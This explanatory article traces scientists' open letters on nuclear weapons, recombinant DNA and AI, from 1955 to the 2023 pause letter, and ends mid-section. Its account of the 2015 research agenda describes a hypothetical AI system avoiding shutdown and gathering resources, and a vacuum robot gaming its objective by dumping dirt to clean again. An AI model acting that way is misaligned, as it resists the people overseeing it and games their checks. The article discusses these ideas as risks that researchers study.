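# Scientists' open letters on AI, extinction and human identity

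## How scientists' open letters work

An open letter is addressed to a specific recipient, such as a government or a profession, but published for everyone to read. Much of its influence comes from who signs it. Since 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have signed a series of open letters, and shorter "statements" and "declarations" that work the same way, warning that AI could harm society, escape human control or end humanity. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, organised many of them. Another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published the best-known short one, the *Statement on AI Risk*, in May 2023. Some of the same people have also drafted or signed texts expressing concern about what AI does to human identity.

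The letters use a few terms that they often leave undefined. Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Existential risk also includes a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a ruined civilisation that never rebuilds. Even an enormous disaster can fall short of both. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and his co-signers, writing about hydrogen bombs in 1955, thought the world might recover within a few centuries even if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

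"Human identity" has three senses in these texts. It can mean a person's own likeness, such as the face and voice copied in a deepfake, a realistic AI-made image or recording of something that did not happen. It can mean whatever sets human beings apart and gives them their dignity. Or it can mean the difference between a human and a machine that passes for one, which matters when people can't tell whether a caller is human. A letter against voice cloning and a letter on human dignity may therefore both use the term but have little else in common.

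### From draft to signature

An organiser drafts a letter, recruits the first signers in private and releases the letter to the press. In recent letters, the organiser then lets the public sign and checks the signatures. Outsiders usually can't see the early steps, but the archives of Russell's 1955 letter on nuclear war show them in some detail.

Russell started from "Man's Peril", a BBC radio talk he gave on 23 December 1954. More than six million people heard it, according to *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, McMaster University's account drawn from the Russell Archives. In the talk he suggested that neutral states might set up a commission of inquiry into the effects of nuclear war. He soon came to prefer a declaration by a few eminent scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he reworked the talk into a draft of one.

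Russell wrote to Albert Einstein first, on 5 April 1955, because he expected other scientists to sign more readily once Einstein had. He enclosed the text and a list of 15 people he meant to approach. Einstein agreed in a three-sentence note dated 11 April and died a week later. Russell heard of the death on a flight from Rome to Paris and thought his plan had collapsed, but he found the note waiting at his hotel.

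Even with Einstein's signature, Russell persuaded only five of the 15 scientists on his list to sign. Niels Bohr, Otto Hahn and Wolfgang Pauli were among those who didn't. Four scientists who weren't on the list also signed, bringing the total to eleven with Russell and Einstein. In the final rush, Russell left one of the eleven, Max Born, off the version he first released. Readers of a finished letter can see who signed, but not how many declined or why, so the names may not represent the views of the whole field.

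Russell presented the text to reporters at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. The signers also invited "the scientists of the world and the general public" to subscribe to a closing resolution, though there was then no easy way to collect such signatures. A web form now makes this easy, but it also makes it easy to sign under a false name. FLI says that every signature it publishes has gone through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its staff. It reserves the label "verified" for people with whom it has had direct contact, or who have declared publicly online that they signed. Most signatures in a large total have therefore passed only an email check, automated filters and a quick staff review, so the verified names are more reliable. None of these checks tests what a signatory knows about AI. Some organisers address this by sorting signatories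 into groups. The Center for AI Safety, for example, tags each person on its page as an AI scientist or an "other notable figure".

### How a letter can have an effect

The oldest way these letters persuade is through the authority of their signatories. Someone who cannot judge the physics of fallout can still see that Einstein was alarmed. The 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto openly relied on this, stating that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

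Who signs a letter may matter more than how many sign it. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, compares Russell's text with the Mainau Declaration, an appeal that Born organised with Hahn's help in the same month. Fifty-two Nobel laureates eventually signed the Mainau text, nearly five times Russell's total. But Blitz, following the historian Lawrence Wittner, judges that it had less impact because Einstein had not signed it and all its signers were non-Communists. Russell had recruited Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel laureate and a member of the French Communist Party. By Blitz's account, that made Russell's text the first joint declaration against nuclear and world war from Communist and non-Communist scientists. This is only one comparison, and it rests on a historian's judgement, but agreement between people who normally disagree does seem harder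 to dismiss.

A letter can also change what the signers' colleagues feel able to say, even if it offers no new evidence about the risk. It does this by creating common knowledge, which is something everyone knows and knows that the others know. Researchers may share a fear for years while each suspects that voicing it would look eccentric, and a public list of respected names removes that suspicion. The Center for AI Safety gives this as a purpose of its statement. It writes in the preamble that people can find it difficult to speak about the most severe risks, and that the text should "create common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously.

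Open letters can also set the agenda. Once a respected group has publicly made a definite demand, other people have to answer it, if only to explain why they refuse. But the organisers cannot choose what the argument then becomes about. According to a short piece on the Genetic Literacy Project site, a 1974 letter on genetic engineering and the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development each raised a fairly specific concern that quickly came to stand in for a range of political, social and even spiritual worries.

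Finally, a letter gives officials something to quote. A minister who would sound alarmist warning that a technology might kill people can attribute the warning to several hundred professors. Good drafters make quoting easy. Russell ended with a formally worded resolution, ready for adoption. The biologists of 1974 addressed one request to the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and listed the three jobs they wanted an advisory committee to do, in a form an official could have copied into a memo.

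### Pages of argument or a single sentence

A long letter has room for reasons, conditions and demands that somebody could later check. But each added sentence is something else a potential signer may object to.

Russell's text runs to more than a thousand words, and the printed version includes footnotes recording three reservations by its signers. Joliot-Curie wanted to add "as a means of settling differences between States" to the question of whether mankind would renounce war, which leaves civil wars and revolutions out of the promise. He also wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all and in the interests of all. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that a "general reduction of armaments" must mean a balanced reduction of all armaments. Russell's text had only eleven signers. A letter with thousands cannot print footnotes for their reservations, so people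 who have them either don't sign or sign and complain to reporters afterwards.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 avoids this. Its only demand, made in 22 words, is that the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, so the heads of AI companies could sign it next to academics who might want those companies restrained. But it gives almost no practical guidance. An official who agrees with it still doesn't know whether to fund research, pass a law or stop a project, and two signers may want opposite things. Nor can anyone say later whether the demand was met, as they could if it had been for laboratories to stop a particular experiment.

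### The manifesto of 1955

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned the public about weapons that governments controlled. Its signers could not have disarmed anyone by changing their own behaviour.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto said, on what it called very good authority, that a bomb could now be made 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If such a bomb exploded near the ground or under water, it would throw radioactive particles into the upper air, which would sink back as deadly dust over an area nobody could predict. Dust of this kind had already reached Japanese fishermen after the American test at Bikini. The manifesto warned that a war with many such bombs might end the human race, but added that no expert would call the worst results certain, only possible.

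Later readers tend to forget that the signers did not think banning the bomb would be enough. They expected that if war broke out, both sides would immediately start making the bombs they had renounced in peacetime, since a side that held back would lose. Russell and Einstein welcomed a ban as a first step that would lower tension, but they wanted governments to give up war itself. The closing resolution urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle all their disputes peacefully.

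No government renounced war, but scientists did meet to appraise the danger, as the manifesto's opening had asked. They held a preliminary conference with a Soviet delegation in London within a month. Political and organisational difficulties delayed a fuller one for two more years, until 1957, when the industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted it at Pugwash in Nova Scotia. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* counts 22 participants, including seven Americans and three Soviets, and describes working groups on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the duties of scientists. The delegates set up a permanent committee, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since.

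McMaster University credits the Pugwash movement with a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. McMaster's claim is plausible, but the university keeps the founder's papers, and eight years of Cold War diplomacy separated the manifesto from the treaty. It is safer to say that the manifesto created an organisation, which then had many years to do useful work.

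### The DNA letter of 1974

The biologists' case is different because the signers asked their own field to stop. Their field worked with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, writes that Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was appalled and contacted Berg to demand that he stop the experiment, and Mertz gave it up.

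Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a warning letter to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it, as Pollack and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022). For two years the worry stayed mostly inside the profession. Then the techniques improved, and scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then one laboratory's restraint no longer protected anybody, because other researchers, according to Time's *Doomsday*, were requesting plasmids (small pieces of bacterial DNA that can carry foreign genes) for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

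The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories urged careful thought before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask anyone to stop. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would delay or even end some worthwhile research.

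Many scientists protested the halt, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed it and calls it the first voluntary moratorium (an agreed stop to an activity) in the history of science. About 150 scientists, along with lawyers, officials and many journalists, then attended the meeting at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975.

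The participants decided to replace most of the halt with rules. A draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment matched to the estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered before leaving, and used bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, stayed off limits. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976.

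Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments and no documented harm to public health. The evidence since Asilomar supports the scientists who had called the risk negligible. That makes Asilomar an awkward model for people who think the danger from AI is real and large, since the field paused over a hazard that turned out to be minor. It is better evidence that researchers can stop when they are unsure of a risk and start again when they know more. Berg thought the episode won the public's trust and headed off restrictive laws. Yi cites critics who object that the participants treated the matter as a technical one and left out both ethics and most of the people the technology might affect. Berg replied that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, and that a three-day meeting had to deal with the planned experiments.

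### Why the biologists could stop

The field was tiny. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes Berg's recollection of a 1971 summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people sat up until midnight drinking beer and arguing over the hazards of genetic engineering. In a community of that size, people know who is working on what, and anyone who ignored the letter would have had to publish the results to colleagues who had honored it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered gene cloning, signed the letter. It also asked researchers to hold off on only two types of experiment. Other work could continue, and a meeting was already expected to decide what came next.

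Berg doubted that the method would work in later disputes. He argued that in 1974 the warning came from the people doing the research, and they settled the matter before entrenched opposition could form. Later disputes involved economic self-interest and irreconcilable moral views. He was thinking of stem cells and genetically modified crops, but his point about money applies more strongly to AI, where companies build the largest systems and compete to sell them.

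Even in biology, the period without commercial pressure was short. Yi shows that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, while the halt was still in force and three months before Asilomar. Boyer went on to commercialise the techniques, which led to the founding of the company Genentech in 1976. In the subsequent race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that had come out of Asilomar.

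## 2015 to 2017: the first letters on AI

The first of the letters on AI appeared in January 2015. Its signers asked for more research on making AI reliable and useful, but did not ask anyone to stop anything. Six months later, many of the same people called for a ban on using AI in weapons. In November 2026, diplomats were still arguing over whether to negotiate such a ban.

### A long weekend in Puerto Rico

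The Future of Life Institute organised the first letter about a year after it was founded in 2014. Its co-founders were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to found Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics; and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University. They ran it with volunteers. None of the five was a leading AI researcher, so a warning from them alone would probably have had little influence in the field.

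The Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Speakers discussed jobs, legal liability and when machines might match human intelligence, and the hours after lunch were free for discussion on the beach. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves until they far exceed people, was science or fiction.

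Aguirre told Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, that the mood was positive and collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said. Brustein points out that the 2015 documents don't mention self-interested companies coming to dominate the field. The researchers in San Juan seem to have seen AI's future as something colleagues could work out together, much as the biologists had in the 1970s.

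### What the first letter said

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. The signers wrote that AI was progressing steadily and that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They recommended research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Their strongest word for the dangers was "pitfalls", and they did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

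A researcher who thought human-level AI was centuries away could comfortably sign the letter, and many signers may have held a similar view. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which had supported the conference, explained the letter to the public a few weeks later in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that most experts and surveys put human-level AI at least decades away, and argued that researchers would need all of that time.

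The list of signers was accordingly very broad. It included the president of the main American association for AI research, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied the danger from superintelligent machines, also signed. *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter and listed the earliest signers in the order they signed. Stuart Russell was first, Musk 37th and the physicist Stephen Hawking 46th. The magazine reported nearly 7,000 signatures by then, and FLI's total had reached 11,251 by September 2026.

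FLI's page gives 28 October 2015 as the publication date, but the letter was public more than nine months earlier. Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) reproduces a tweet of 11 January in which Musk linked to the letter, and the news agency AFP covered it the next day. FLI's pages for the January conference and the July weapons letter also have later dates, in October 2015 and February 2016 respectively. These are probably the dates on which FLI put up the current pages, although FLI doesn't explain them.

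### The attached research agenda

The letter contained almost no detail about what to study. Those details were in an attached document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published as an article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

Much of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" concerns ordinary problems. It says that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US road deaths, carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It also asks how labour markets would change, who should pay when a machine causes an accident, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

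"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divided reliability into four problems for computer scientists. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means checking that those requirements were the right ones. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could meet that requirement by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, so its engineers should have specified a clean floor instead. Security concerns manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system after it has started running.

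The long-term part of the agenda extends these problems to machines that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and discusses loss of control. It argues that a system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid interruptions, including being switched off, even if it doesn't hate people or want to live. The system may also try to acquire information and other resources, because these help with many different tasks. The agenda therefore proposes work on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist being shut down or changed.

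"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the 2015 open letter, compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. It argued that the research was justified if the chance of building very capable AI was more than negligible, and didn't claim that such AI was likely soon. It also pointed out that confident denials had a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison is a good argument for a modest research budget, but a much weaker one for halting AI development, which would cost far more and which nobody in 2015 used it to support.

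Russell and his co-authors acknowledged that scepticism about the more dramatic scenarios was common in the field. They quoted a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that had found "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still favoured more research on unexpected behaviour in complex systems. Some critics had called the agenda "anti-AI". Russell and his co-authors rejected the label, answering that AI researchers had a duty to make sure their work had good results.

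### From research proposal to doomsday warning

Some early coverage was accurate. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) described two of its professors joining a call for research. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was also measured, although it attributed concerns about weapons and loss of control to the letter itself, when they appear in the attachment.

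Other outlets emphasized danger in their headlines, including Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* and TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015). Latin Post wrote that Musk and Hawking had "issued" the letter, although 36 people had signed before either of them. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research* placed Hawking's separate warning that AI could end humanity next to the letter, so readers could easily take it as the view of everyone who had signed.

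The organisers were partly responsible for this. Musk and Hawking drew attention that a list of computer science professors would not have, and journalists naturally connected the letter with what the two men had been saying elsewhere. The same thing happened when FLI announced its research grants that summer. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reproduces a press report with that headline, in which Tegmark complains that the Terminator scenario distracts people from the real issues.

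### Ten million dollars for research

Funding soon followed the 2015 letter. On 15 January, four days after Musk's tweet, CSER (2015) announced that he was giving $10 million for a research programme that FLI would run. Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest was for fields such as economics and law. Musk gave the researchers' support as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". But he had also spoken at the conference, so he might have given the money without the letter.

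Nearly 300 teams applied for funding. The foundation Open Philanthropy thought the good proposals needed more than the $6 million available in the first round, so it added $1,186,000. Its advisers included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. FLI funded 37 projects. Three tried to have machines learn what people want from human behaviour. Others studied how to explain a system's decisions, AI's economic effects and human control of weapons. FLI set aside $1.5 million for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge.

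Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first formal call for proposals in the field, and the first grants explicitly meant to bring AI safety into mainstream academic research. It also acknowledged that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, and that the research might turn out to be useless. Some strong applicants dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were small relative to the work of applying. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, was under-represented. The programme gave academics a reason to enter the field, but it placed no obligations on the companies building AI, and the letter hadn't asked for any.

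### The July letter against autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015, at a large international AI conference, researchers released a letter with a firmer demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signers meant weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people matching a description. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots choose every target.

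The signers' main argument was that an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, which they thought would be feasible within years. Unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons don't need costly materials that are hard to obtain, so the signers thought every significant military power could mass-produce them and they would eventually reach the black market. They predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", well suited to assassination and to killing members of one ethnic group. They acknowledged that robots could spare soldiers' lives, but replied that fewer losses would make it easier to go to war.

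The signers also had a professional interest. They wrote that most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons and feared that those who did would provoke a public backlash against the field. Stuart Russell made the same point in GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), calling robots that track and kill people "repulsive".

More than 1,000 researchers had signed when the letter came out. A later copy distributed by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them (about 15 per cent) from AI and robotics researchers. The total was 34,378 by May 2026. The larger figures therefore mostly measure support outside the field.

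Before the letter appeared, governments had met on the subject in April 2015 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Toby Walsh, the Australian AI professor who organised the letter, told Communications of the ACM that he wanted to "help move the UN talks along". The convention's members agreed in December 2016 to discuss the matter formally. Britain was among the reluctant governments. ITPro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN* quotes its 2015 position that existing humanitarian law regulated these weapons sufficiently.

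### The founders' letter of 2017

Walsh organised a second letter in August 2017, this time from founders of AI and robotics companies. Press reports counted 116 signatories from 26 countries, though FLI's page lists 110 signatures. Musk signed again, along with Hinton, Bengio and two of DeepMind's founders. The UN had cancelled the first meeting of its new group of government experts, due on 21 August, because a few states hadn't paid their contributions. Walsh said in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the talks had stalled for lack of a few hundred thousand dollars.

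As that title shows, journalists reported the letter as a demand for a ban. Walsh did favour one, but the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) never uses the word. The founders who signed it asked governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", so people who doubted that a ban would work could also sign.

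Ryan Gariepy, chief technology officer of Clearpath Robotics and the first person to sign, was one of the doubters. He told IEEE Spectrum that he hadn't found any technical feature that distinguishes a fully autonomous weapon from a partly autonomous one and that an outsider could easily check. A drone may need only a software change to go from partly to fully autonomous. He preferred reliable records of which person authorised an attack. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney who had signed the 2015 letter, called enforcement "highly problematic" and worried that a ban would leave countries that obeyed it exposed to those that didn't.

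The most serious objection to the weapons letters is that a ban would be hard to verify. If the weapons are cheap and need no rare materials, as the letters said, inspectors have very little to look for. The signers had cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as precedents. Those treaties show that governments can outlaw a kind of weapon, but not how anyone would verify a limit on software. Gariepy thought that international agreement might still pressure governments not to use such weapons, even without a specific ban.

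### The UN talks in late 2026

The expert group eventually agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether they should be binding. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. According to Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on "killer robots"*, the five countries that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, and China abstained.

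That majority couldn't decide the matter at the weapons convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. The proposal failed, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the members had settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

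The members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

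More than eleven years after the first weapons letter, there is no ban and no agreement to negotiate one. The signers' forecast has held up better, since armed forces are building more autonomy into their weapons, although Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) cautions that public information doesn't always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

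### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017, FLI held its second conference on AI, this time at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants produced 23 short principles, which other researchers and members of the public then signed. The principles covered research funding, the conduct of developers and the long-term future.

In one principle, the participants advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities, since there was no consensus on them. A signer could doubt that superintelligence was coming, but shouldn't make plans that depended on its being impossible. Another principle is that superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation. This went well beyond the letter of January 2015, whose signers hadn't mentioned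 superintelligence.

The AI principles were voluntary and much more general than the biologists' containment rules. They didn't specify who would judge whether a project served all humanity, or what should happen if it didn't, so a company could endorse them without changing its plans. Six years later, the March 2023 pause letter cited them in support of a much more specific demand.

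## March 2023: the call for a six-month pause

In its earlier letters on AI, the Future of Life Institute had asked for research and for a ban on certain weapons. In March 2023, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released a stronger model called GPT-4, and its rivals were rushing out their own products. Later that month, the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to halt part of their ordinary work, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months.

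The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives 22 March as the letter's publication date, but the letter reached the press on 28 and 29 March, after FLI had privately gathered the first signatures. According to *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with the heads of several non-profits and AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

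### The argument for stopping

The drafters started from the premise that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. They cited 12 books and papers in support, and press interviews in which Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, acknowledged the dangers.

They also claimed that such systems were already arriving. Their evidence was OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers who had experimented with the model. This evidence was less independent, because Microsoft was backing OpenAI and both companies stood to gain if GPT-4 looked impressive.

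"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued that nobody was preparing properly for advanced AI. It cited one of the 2017 Asilomar principles, which held that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with matching care. The letter said that labs had instead entered an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control.

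"Pause Giant AI Experiments" then asks four questions, all clearly meant to be answered no. The first two are whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate every job, even the fulfilling ones. The others are whether we should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The third question comes close to the later letters on human identity, since people could become obsolete without anyone killing them. The letter does not contain the word "extinction", and a reader could take "replace us" to mean losing our jobs, our place in the world or our lives.

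The drafters said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. They proposed that labs develop powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the stronger that confidence should be. They also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The drafters agreed and said that point was "now."

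### What was supposed to happen in the six months

FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research could continue. FLI said that only a "very small pool of actors" could do the work it wanted paused.

A joint pause was central to the plan because a lab that paused alone would lose ground to its competitors, even if every lab preferred to go slower. The Future of Life Institute believed the companies wanted a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove the pressure to keep going.

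During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing how labs followed them. Developers were also to help governments create:

- regulators dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other ways of telling real material from synthetic, and of tracing leaked models;
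- a system of auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

Most of the measures on this list don't depend on a pause. A government could set up a regulator while labs kept training larger models, and FLI conceded that the measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the proposed pause would help "channel the political will" for them.

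The drafters listed several precedents for a pause, including human cloning, changes to the human germline (the DNA that people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. FLI later added the biologists' halt on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. But the biologists had asked their own field to stop, while FLI was asking companies to hold back their main product as they competed to sell it. The head of the company with the strongest model did not sign.

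### What the demand left undefined

The letter gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". On 31 March, FLI suggested using the total computation used in a training run, which it said most researchers considered a good proxy. It said a pause "could, for example," apply to runs above some threshold, but didn't suggest a number.

GPT-4 was an awkward benchmark for the pause. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, that OpenAI had released the model with an unprecedented lack of openness. They also argued that new capabilities no longer came mainly from larger models, and that developers were getting more out of existing ones by connecting them to other software. If they were right, a company could have obeyed a limit on computation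 and still made its products considerably more capable.

The letter also didn't name an inspector or list the "key actors". The protocols were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard borrowed from criminal trials. A footnote claimed "ample legal precedent" for this standard, but its example was a set of international principles under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a considerably weaker requirement.

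The time limit also fits poorly with the rule behind it. If labs should build powerful AI only once people are justifiably confident in its safety, the halt should last until they are, however long that takes. FLI wrote "at least" six months, but it didn't say what would happen if six months passed with no protocols in place.

Altman made a related complaint, that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). He also said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, a pause that spring might have changed little at the company that seemed to be its most obvious target.

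### Signatures, real and false

Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Bengio and Russell were the best-known AI researchers to sign. Other signatories included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three researchers at DeepMind, one of them the FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna.

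The published number of signatures passed 1,800 by 31 March and reached 27,565 by 5 May. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page showed 31,810 on 30 May 2026, so about 87 per cent of the signatures had arrived within six weeks of the release. The 2015 letter against autonomous weapons had slightly more signatures on that date. A figure of "over 50,000" that circulated in spring 2023 is well above any total FLI published. It may include names that FLI had not yet checked.

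Some of the early signatures were fake. Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and pranksters used the open form to add other people's names. Brandon Gorrell, writing for the news site Pirate Wires, saw Altman and Bill Gates near the top of the list, which made it look as if Altman was asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told him that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cites a Vice report that the list had also included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun opposed the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over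 'Fake Signatures'*.

FLI stopped displaying new names until it could catch up on checking them, and said it had directly verified those near the top. The most important signatures were real. Bengio's institute, Mila, for example, announced his in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Still, publishing names before checking them hurt the letter's credibility. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it".

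### Researchers who objected to being cited

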